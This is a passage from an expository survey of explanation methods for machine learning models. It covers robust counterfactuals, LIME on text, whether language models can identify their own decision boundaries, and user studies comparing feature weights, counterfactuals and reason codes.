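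Surrogates are more stable when retraining changes the model only slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations. With the default bins and a very wide kernel, each coefficient is the difference between two average outputs, so if retraining changes each output by at most 0.01, each coefficient changes by at most 0.02. Two nearly tied features can still swap ranks.

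### Counterfactuals with a margin

Methods for robust counterfactuals push the point farther into the new class. They differ mainly in how they decide when it is far enough:

- ROAR assumes that the weights of a linear model can change by a limited amount, and prepares for the worst combination. For a neural network, it uses a LIME surrogate.
- APΔS makes small random changes to a network's parameters and accepts a point only if all 1,378 altered networks give it the desired class. If fewer than 99.5% of such networks agreed, the chance of this happening would be below 0.1%.
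- RNCE checks *every* parameter change within a fixed range.
- BetaRCE trains 32 versions of the model on resampled data and looks for a point that is very likely to stay valid.
- RobX adds noise to the point and checks that the desired class keeps a high probability that varies little. If it doesn't, RobX moves the point toward a training example that passes.

In the linear loan example, if the two weights and the constant can each change by 0.02, the score at (0.884, 0.488) can fall by 0.02 × (0.884 + 0.488 + 1), or 0.047. Allowing for this fall, as ROAR does, adds about 0.05, or 10%, to the applicant's distance of 0.48.

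The table shows how these methods rank on two of the datasets in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark. "Still valid" is the average share of altered models that gave an initially valid counterfactual the desired class. "Size" is the average change per feature, scaled by median absolute deviations.

| | Credit: still valid | Credit: size | Cancer: still valid | Cancer: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
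| Nearest training example | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| ROAR with LIME | 93% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

The most reliable methods required much larger changes. On the credit data, balanced RobX required changes more than twice as large as Wachter and colleagues' method. The strict version required changes three times as large but wasn't noticeably more robust. Distance alone doesn't make a counterfactual reliable, since the nearest training example was almost as far away as RNCE's counterfactual but failed much more often.

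A margin can also add little or no distance to a counterfactual. On the credit data, APΔS was more robust than Wachter and colleagues' method and required smaller changes, so their search can't have been finding the nearest boundary points. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which several robust methods likewise found closer counterfactuals than ordinary methods did.

The cancer column shows the limits of such guarantees. APΔS's counterfactuals survived 94% of small parameter changes but only 11% of retrainings with new starting weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba based its range of parameter changes on those produced by brief updates, about 0.0075 for the cancer networks and 0.048 for the credit networks, so the cancer counterfactuals had to withstand much smaller changes. Using a larger range isn't a simple fix, because two independently trained networks can make similar predictions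 with completely different parameters. When Kostrzewa and Zięba based the range on such networks in a small test, APΔS found no counterfactuals.

The table also makes ROAR look better than it is. On a wine dataset, 93% of its valid counterfactuals stayed valid after the changes, but 27% of its answers weren't valid even for the original model, a familiar problem with relying on a LIME surrogate. These results come from small networks with numerical features, and every feature was free to change. Jiang and colleagues add that, for complex models, a high score at the counterfactual may not be enough, because the score can drop sharply nearby. RobX therefore checks the surrounding points too.

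A margin also helps an applicant who can't follow the advice exactly. Someone told to raise her salary by £5,342.04 will probably end up slightly above or below that figure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that computes a region of valid counterfactuals, which would show her how far she can deviate from the advice. A lender could avoid some of the extra distance a margin adds by promising to honor a counterfactual for a fixed period, whatever the new model outputs.

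### Whether stability is a virtue

Stability is only worth having in an explanation that is also faithful and, for a counterfactual, reasonably close to the original input. A program that tells every applicant "income matters most", regardless of the model, is perfectly stable. Its Jaccard index is 1, its Lipschitz estimate is 0, and retraining never affects it. A counterfactual method could be almost as stable if it told all applicants to match the bank's safest customer, however much they differ from that customer.

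Robustness and accuracy can conflict in practice. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, models whose correct explanations can be calculated. LIME was the least robust of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

If an explanation changes between runs on the same model and input, the method is always at fault. Explanations of different inputs may be right to differ. For example, the curved loan model f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1 has gradient (0.8, 6x2), so the gradient's Lipschitz estimate is 6. An explanation that gave x2 the same weight everywhere would score better on stability, but it would not show that x2 matters more as it grows.

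Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model should see everything that influences it, including noise in the background of an image. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the aspects that matter consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. That is reasonable for a scientist but would serve a refused loan applicant poorly. If the bank's model approves someone almost identical to her, a smoothed explanation could hide her best grounds for complaint.

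## Text classifiers and language models

Text can't be changed in steps as small as adding a pound to an applicant's income. Replacing one word in a film review can change its meaning slightly ("good" to "great") or reverse it ("good" to "bad"). There is no halfway point between two words, so bisection and gradient steps don't work on the text itself.

A modern text classifier first converts its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and the decision boundary lies in the space of these lists. An optimizer can search this space for the nearest boundary point, but usually no sentence has exactly that representation. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy differ substantially in how far a representation must move to change the prediction. Replacing only the final classifier altered the counterfactuals but left accuracy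 largely unchanged.

An explanation in words requires rewriting the text and querying the model with each version. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 one-word substitutions and 170 billion two-word substitutions. If no single substitution changes the prediction, it is rarely possible to prove that a search has found the smallest edit.

The smallest change is also harder to define for text. Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, so it treats "great" and "bad" as equally far from "good". The main alternative compares the meanings of the two texts, usually through their representations. But reversing a review's verdict changes its meaning, so this distance penalizes the change the counterfactual requires.

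### Deleting words

LIME avoids the problem of substitutions by only deleting words. When it deletes one of the document's d distinct words, it removes every occurrence. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) studies the default version, which takes 5,000 samples. In each sample, the number of distinct words deleted, s, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to d. The sample's weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))²/(2ν²)), where the kernel width ν is 0.25.

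A document with half its words removed has a weight of 0.50. If the original has 30 distinct words, only one sample in 30 is missing exactly one word.

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the weights that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0. They also consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a 1 or 0 for the presence of each word, the rule is

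food + about × everything − food × about × everything.

LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations of its terms, so we can explain each term separately. For a long review and a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give a weight of about 0.5 to each word in a product of two and about 0.3 to each word in a product of three. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

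This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't show the reader how to change the output. In a review with all three words, deleting "food" doesn't change the output because the other two remain. The smallest deletion that does is "food" and one of the others.

LIME also does well on linear models of text. These often use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. With a wide kernel and no dominant word, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because the vector of TF-IDF values is rescaled to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Since the factor is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words' contributions correctly, which it doesn't always do for tabular data. Experiments with the default kernel matched this prediction closely.

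For more complicated models, the kernel width still matters. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight when ν was about 0.1 and a positive weight when ν was above 0.2. Because LIME only deletes words, it can't show the effect of a word that isn't there. If a spam filter is more likely to flag emails without a greeting, LIME has no feature for the missing greeting, whereas a counterfactual could add a greeting.

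### Replacing words instead

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "movie bad", unlike the sentences a classifier learned from. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead creates 20 samples by choosing which words to keep in each and having a language model replace the rest with fluent text. The replacements should preserve the predicted class in half the samples and change it in the other half. As with CLEAR's balanced neighborhood, the linear formula is then likely to be fitted to samples from both sides of the boundary.

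Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 sentences and measured how well each explanation's weights picked out the words that people had marked as important, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences. The improvements they report imply that LIME scored about 0.51 and 0.25.

These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation will highlight that word and lose points for it. LIME-LLM also tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so expectations about what should matter influence the samples. The choice of replacement also affects the weights, because swapping "terrible" for "great" has a different effect from swapping it for "poor".

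### Surrogates for generated text

A chatbot returns text rather than a probability, so a surrogate needs some other number to fit, such as how much the reply changes when the prompt changes. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for code to sort a list. If removing the word "sort" leads to a completely different program, LIME treats the word as important.

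*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also fits a surrogate to edited prompts, but measures how much each edit changes the prompt's meaning. It uses Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance the words of one text must move to match those of the other, in a space where similar words are close together.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that deleting single words or parts of words corrupts the grammar and produces noise. It adapts LIME to switch whole sentences on and off, as a baseline for its own method. This also reduces the number of possible samples, since a prompt of eight sentences has only 256 versions. However, the explanation can't show which part of a sentence mattered.

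These methods estimate which parts of a prompt influence the reply. They don't locate a decision boundary, because free text has none until someone sorts the replies into classes, such as refusals and answers.

### A minimal edit, step by step

Language models can also write counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give an example with a one-line film review:

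1. Ask the model to classify the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." It answers "negative".
2. Ask which words led to that label. It lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage".
3. Ask it to change as few of those words as possible to make the label positive. It writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience."
4. Submit the new review for classification. The answer is "positive", so the counterfactual is valid.

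The new review differs from the original in three words, but the procedure doesn't check whether changing two would have been enough. An extra step could restore the original words one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the label positive, much as Growing Spheres does with features.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models produced valid counterfactuals far more often. On film reviews, the share rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Asking the models to identify the important words first gave the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20 comparisons, but didn't consistently make the edits more likely to be valid.

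A high success rate here doesn't show that a model can describe its own decision boundary, because rewriting a bad review as a glowing one would change the answer of almost any competent classifier. A harder test is whether the model can find the smallest change that alters its answer.

### Whether a model can name its nearest boundary point

This is difficult to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows the right answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem by using tables small enough to search completely. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether their income is above $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers queried the model on all of them, which mapped its whole boundary. They did the same for 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart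 patients, each described by four features.

They then asked the model to alter each input so that its prediction would change. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. For example, making someone 8 years older and raising their education by one level is a distance of (8/79 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.07. The *excess distance* is how much farther the model's counterfactual is from the input than the nearest valid one.

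The table gives the results for income. "Free" means the model could make any change, and "minimal" means it was prompted for the smallest change and told how to measure it.

| | Valid, free | Excess distance, free | Valid, minimal | Exactly nearest, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 0.15 | 50% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14 | 15% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% | 0.11 | 11% | 4% |
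| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% | 0.06 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.11 | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 0.15 | 52% | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 26% |

When free to make any change, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but they altered the inputs much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot by an average of 16% of the data's full span for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which gives a reader almost no information about where the boundary is.

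Asking for minimal changes produced the opposite error. On the income task, most changes were too small to reach the boundary, so average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, 2.9% of answers were exactly the nearest counterfactual with free changes, compared with 14.9% with minimal ones.

The valid minimal answers were close to the best possible, with an average excess of only 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But this average excludes failed attempts, and a small change is most likely to succeed when the input is already near the boundary. The average therefore isn't evidence that o3 could find a more distant boundary.

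### Checking for other explanations

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the experimental setup could explain the failures:

- **Prompt wording.** They tried 20 versions of each request with Llama 3.3 70B. None produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.
- **Distance.** With three other distance measures, including one based on meaning, Llama's validity was 100% for free changes and 12% to 13% for minimal ones. (The paper describes these as results for houses, but its figures for the original distance match the income task.)
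- **An inconsistent boundary.** They asked the income question in 50 different ways. Llama's predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings.
- **Arithmetic.** Given four candidates, the reasoning models picked the nearest one at least 98% of the time. The other models managed 58% to 72%, so arithmetic may explain some of their errors but not those of o3.

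A more likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces. The model often discussed the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling the model to propose at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each raised validity on the house task from 21% to only 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

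*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested validity on a wider range of tasks, using seven open models. It checked each counterfactual both in a new conversation and with the original request still visible. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals for two of the models.

| | Llama 3.3 70B, new | Llama, request visible | Mistral Small 24B, new | Mistral, request visible |
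|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |
| Relations between sentences | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

The test in the new conversation is the proper one, because a model that has the requested answer in its context may repeat it. Such repetition probably explains why Mistral's score in mathematics rose from 0% to 86%.

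The low mathematics scores may reflect arithmetic errors rather than poor self-knowledge. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. The weight triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles, to give 16 pounds. Asked to make the answer 25, Llama changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, but it should have been 3.5. Llama then solved the new problem and got 26, but the correct answer was 22. Neither mistake has much to do with explaining a decision.

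Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often. In their table, however, the larger Llama model did better on all six datasets, and the other model families gave mixed results.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in these two studies. The 2026 studies described here include some newer ones, but they don't repeat the test of whether a model can find its exact nearest boundary point, so it is unclear whether current models still fail it.

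The most favorable evidence is about a different ability, that of explaining one answer in a way that helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Other language models acted as the observers and predicted the answers first without the explanation and then with it.

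The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were useful on average. But about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. It said that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

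Models' explanations of their own answers may contain some real self-knowledge. They helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a plausible explanation from another model provided most of the benefit.

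In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared language models' explanations of their own choices with a linear surrogate. They had the models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices across a whole theme, rather than around one input. The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of held-out choices. But the attribute the language model named as most important matched the regression's only 61.0% of the time.

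Even 61% may overstate the models' self-knowledge. If the ratings were drawn evenly, usually only one or two attributes favored the chosen option, and naming one of those at random would match the regression about half the time. But the regression only estimates why a model chose an option, so some mismatches may come from errors in the regression.

Language models seem to be worst at predicting their own behavior near a decision boundary, where accurate prediction matters most for finding a minimal counterfactual. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.2 and several Claude models, could predict which requests they would refuse. Their ability to distinguish requests they would refuse from those they wouldn't fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the models' behavior there varied from one attempt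 to the next.

Longer and more realistic cases are also difficult. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for a small, plausible change that would make a particular wrong answer right. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a man to a woman, which didn't change its answer. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87% of the questions correctly but succeeded in only 63% of its attempts. The test may be unfairly hard, because the target was the first other option on the list, and some options can't be made correct with a small change. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgments about whether a change was plausible, including many about its own attempts. MedGemma made the rest, and no clinician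 checked the judgments.

### What the tests leave out

The exact tests use two to four features and two possible answers. Finding the smallest change to a long document that alters the prediction is probably harder, but a reader of the explanation might not need the exact minimum. A counterfactual slightly past the boundary would fail Mayne and Kearns's strictest measure but could still be useful.

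The tests also compare explanations with a model's behavior, not with the computation that produced it. A model could correctly identify its nearest boundary point by predicting how any sensible system would answer. It could also describe the main influences on a decision well but be wrong about how far each would have to change to alter the decision.

Finally, the models had to answer without testing their proposals. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) removes this restriction by letting a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself. It found that models are poor at estimating what they would have decided in a different situation, but a query gives them the actual answer. For the house task, trying all 20 floor areas with the other features fixed would take at most 19 new queries, and an exhaustive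 search would take 1,599. A model with this access could search for its boundary as an outside auditor does, so it wouldn't need to know the boundary in advance.

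## Whether the explanations help people

Almost all the tests so far compare an explanation with the model it describes. The few that involve a reader use a simple rule or another language model in place of a person. An explanation can score well on these tests and still be useless to someone who misreads it.

People who favor feature weights and people who favor counterfactuals tend to have different readers in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues think of someone who has to decide whether to trust a model and knows enough about the subject to notice when the model relies on the wrong things. Mothilal and colleagues think of a refused loan applicant. If the bank tells her that the reason was "poor credit history", she still doesn't know what to do next, because changing the most important feature may not reverse the decision, or she may be unable to change it.

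Both sides can be right because people use explanations for different tasks. One reader wants to find a model's faults, another wants to predict what it will do with new inputs, and an applicant wants to change the model's decision. If an explanation helps with one of these tasks, that is only weak evidence that it helps with the others.

### Catching faults

The best-known evidence for feature weights comes from three experiments in the 2016 LIME paper. The first compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on email headers with a version trained on data with many of the misleading words removed. The original scored higher on newsgroup test posts, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%, but the cleaned version did better on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, with 69.0% against 57.3%.

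Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to compare explanations from the two classifiers and choose the one they thought would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 workers, who each saw six documents with up to six words highlighted per document. With LIME's explanations and SP-LIME's choice of documents, workers chose correctly 89% of the time. The greedy method, a crude counterfactual search, also worked well, but less well than LIME. No group saw the documents without explanations, so we can compare the 89% only with the 50% expected from guessing.

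In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each produced a cleaned classifier. Five new people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50, producing 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each chain of three people took less than 11 minutes in total. With SP-LIME, each chain removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers chose 174 of them.

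For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two were mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without it. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

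The students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations, and the study had no control group to check this. It also didn't show them a good classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could mean that the explanations made students more suspicious in general. The rise from 12 to 25 is better evidence that the explanations helped, because those students named the actual fault.

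These faults were easy to recognize once someone pointed to them. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but a strange weight on one of 20 credit features is much harder to notice. Counterfactuals can expose faults too, as flip points did with the credit card model that required a bill of −$2,310,000, but the method's inventors spotted that fault, which is little evidence that other people would.

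### Predicting the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs, an ability researchers call *simulatability*. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared how well five kinds of explanation help people do this. The five included LIME, a counterfactual method and a combination of methods. The models were neural networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, or predict income from the Adult census data.

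Their counterfactual method, Decision Boundary, samples altered inputs and, among those the model puts in the other class, picks the one with the fewest changes. It then shows the changes one at a time, with the model's score after each. Prototype is a modified network that classifies an input by its most similar known example and shows that example to the reader. The Composite explanation combines these two methods with LIME and Anchors.

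The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. There were two tests:

- **Forward test.** Students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions.
- **Counterfactual test.** Students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, then tried again with an explanation of the original prediction.

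The score is the change in accuracy between the first and second attempts. To keep students from succeeding by guessing the true label, Hase and Bansal balanced the original inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the forward test, they also kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability and would reveal the answer.

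The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns group all 2,166 responses by dataset, and the last two group the same responses by test.

| | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
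| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only those for LIME on income data and Prototype in the counterfactual test are distinguishable from zero. Even these are uncertain, since 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average if no method worked. Students also saw the same material twice, so practice may account for part of any gain.

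On income data, the gap between LIME and Decision Boundary is six points, and each figure is uncertain by about nine or ten points, so the study doesn't show that LIME is better than counterfactuals. It also doesn't clearly support combining methods. The Composite explanation included everything in the LIME explanation, yet students who received it barely improved on income data.

One of the reviews shows why a single boundary crossing can be hard to use. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its rating of an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The Decision Boundary explanation showed that replacing three words with "sappy", "link" and "unique" also made the rating negative, but it's hard to tell whether the two edits affect the model similarly. LIME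 was no more helpful, giving every word a weight below 0.04. After seeing explanations from different methods, students gave the right answer in only seven of 13 cases.

### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings, but the ratings didn't predict whether students would answer correctly. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help people.

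In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people predict an AI's decisions less accurately when its explanations are less correct. They simulated a classifier of time series (curves of values over time), so they knew exactly which part of each curve determined its class. The 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted region that overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on their group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves.

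Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%, but accuracy didn't fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small differences in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to readers, although faithfulness here was measured as overlap with a known region, not as the R² of a surrogate. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

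Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a serious problem for LIME and similar methods, because readers usually can't tell how faithful an explanation is, and this evidence suggests they can't rely on their feeling of understanding either.

The evidence for language models is somewhat better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers made people more accurate, and more confident, in predicting the answers to altered questions. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Many such studies have language models make the predictions instead of people, as the test of 18 models in the previous section did. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this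 role can bypass the explanations, so their scores may not show what a person would learn.

### Counterfactuals against feature weights

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They randomly assigned 236 online participants to receive no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual or an *interval* counterfactual. The model predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. The single counterfactual was the most similar house that the model would price €50,000 lower, and the interval counterfactual gave a range for each feature instead of one value.

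In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and its explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, with errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller. In the second part, participants saw only the house and tried to predict the model's output, and no group did significantly better than any other.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but the types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. The first part also measures how well people estimate prices with the model's help, not how well they understand the model. The second part tests understanding more directly, and none of the explanations proved effective in it. In a third part, the interval group chose to rely on the model more often, at least when they could see all ten features. Because the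 study didn't vary the model's accuracy, it can't show whether they would also have trusted a bad model.

According to Röber and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found that people consider single counterfactuals useful and satisfying, but only some found that counterfactuals objectively improve understanding.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, with or without an AI's advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights. Both seemed to improve decisions slightly, but neither improvement met their significance threshold.

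In a further analysis, counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If the adjustment is added to the effect, as is usual, almost all of the benefit came when the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals may therefore help people reject bad advice, but this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

### The nearest change and the easiest one

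Counterfactuals should have their greatest advantage when someone wants to change a decision. But the nearest boundary point minimizes a mathematical distance, which may have little to do with how much effort the person would need to reach it.

The linear loan model f(x) = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 − 1 illustrates three ways an explanation can fail to help people. An applicant at (0.5, 0.2) scores −0.48, and she would reach the nearest boundary point under L1 distance by raising x1 by 0.6.

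- **Costs.** Suppose a unit of change in the first feature takes four times as much effort as a unit in the second. Raising the first by 0.6 then costs 2.4, while raising the second by 0.8 also reaches the boundary and costs only 0.8.
- **Fixed attributes.** If she can't change the first feature at all, the advice is useless, and she has to raise the second by 0.8.
- **Causal links.** Suppose each unit she adds to the first feature also adds half a unit to the second. Her score then rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per unit, so she needs to raise the first feature by only 0.44. If each unit instead *lowers* the second by a full unit, her score rises by only 0.2 per unit. Following the original advice would leave her at −0.36, and the bank would refuse her again.

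Distances are difficult to set because data about other people don't show how hard a change would be for the person receiving the explanation. Scaling by median absolute deviation, for example, treats a change in age as small because ages vary widely, but nobody can choose their age. Mothilal and colleagues note that a new degree is hard to get however common degrees are, but DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1 by default. Users can set their own weights and limits, such as a maximum income, but they have to know which values to enter.

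*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) followed 41 people through realistic credit applications over two days, and its results support modeling separately for each person how much effort they think a change would take. In a survey of about 200 people, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that feasibility and trust were the best predictors of satisfaction with a counterfactual.

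To account for causal links between features, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, recommend looking for the smallest set of actions instead of the nearest point. They argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. In the example where the first feature raises the second, the applicant takes one action and ends up at about (0.94, 0.42). That point is farther from her starting position than the nearest boundary point, but reaching it takes less effort. But this approach requires knowing how the features affect each other, and a wrong causal model would give wrong advice.

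### When the algorithm doesn't know enough

No measure of how hard a change is can include everything about a person's life. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of an applicant whose childcare duties prevent her from working more shifts. A counterfactual that recommends a higher income doesn't tell her whether using less of her credit limit would work instead.

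Participants in the experiment played career counselors. Each task gave them the résumé of a student who had been rejected for an internship, with four skills rated from zero to five stars. They chose courses to raise the ratings enough for the student to succeed next time, and they earned a larger bonus if the student could finish sooner. A logistic regression made the hiring decisions, and there were seven ways to make each résumé succeed. The model had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, following the counterfactual took three semesters, although another choice of courses took two.

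The first experiment, with 100 participants, compared counterfactuals with *reason codes*, which list the three most important skills to improve, in order. Students were about equally likely to succeed with either. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, participants who received reason codes found faster plans. Most participants who received counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those who received reason codes more often considered speed as well.

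A second experiment added the size of each skill's importance to the list, as a surrogate's weights would, but this did not significantly improve results. In a third, participants received two counterfactuals instead of one. They made more successful applications than with reason codes, but were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

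The task favored reason codes, because a ranked list is a good guide to a linear model with four features. With a neural network and dozens of features, an applicant would have to guess much more about how far to change each one. The lists also came from the hiring model itself. A bank that took its reason codes from a LIME surrogate would add the surrogate's errors, which often made recourse fail in the earlier tests.
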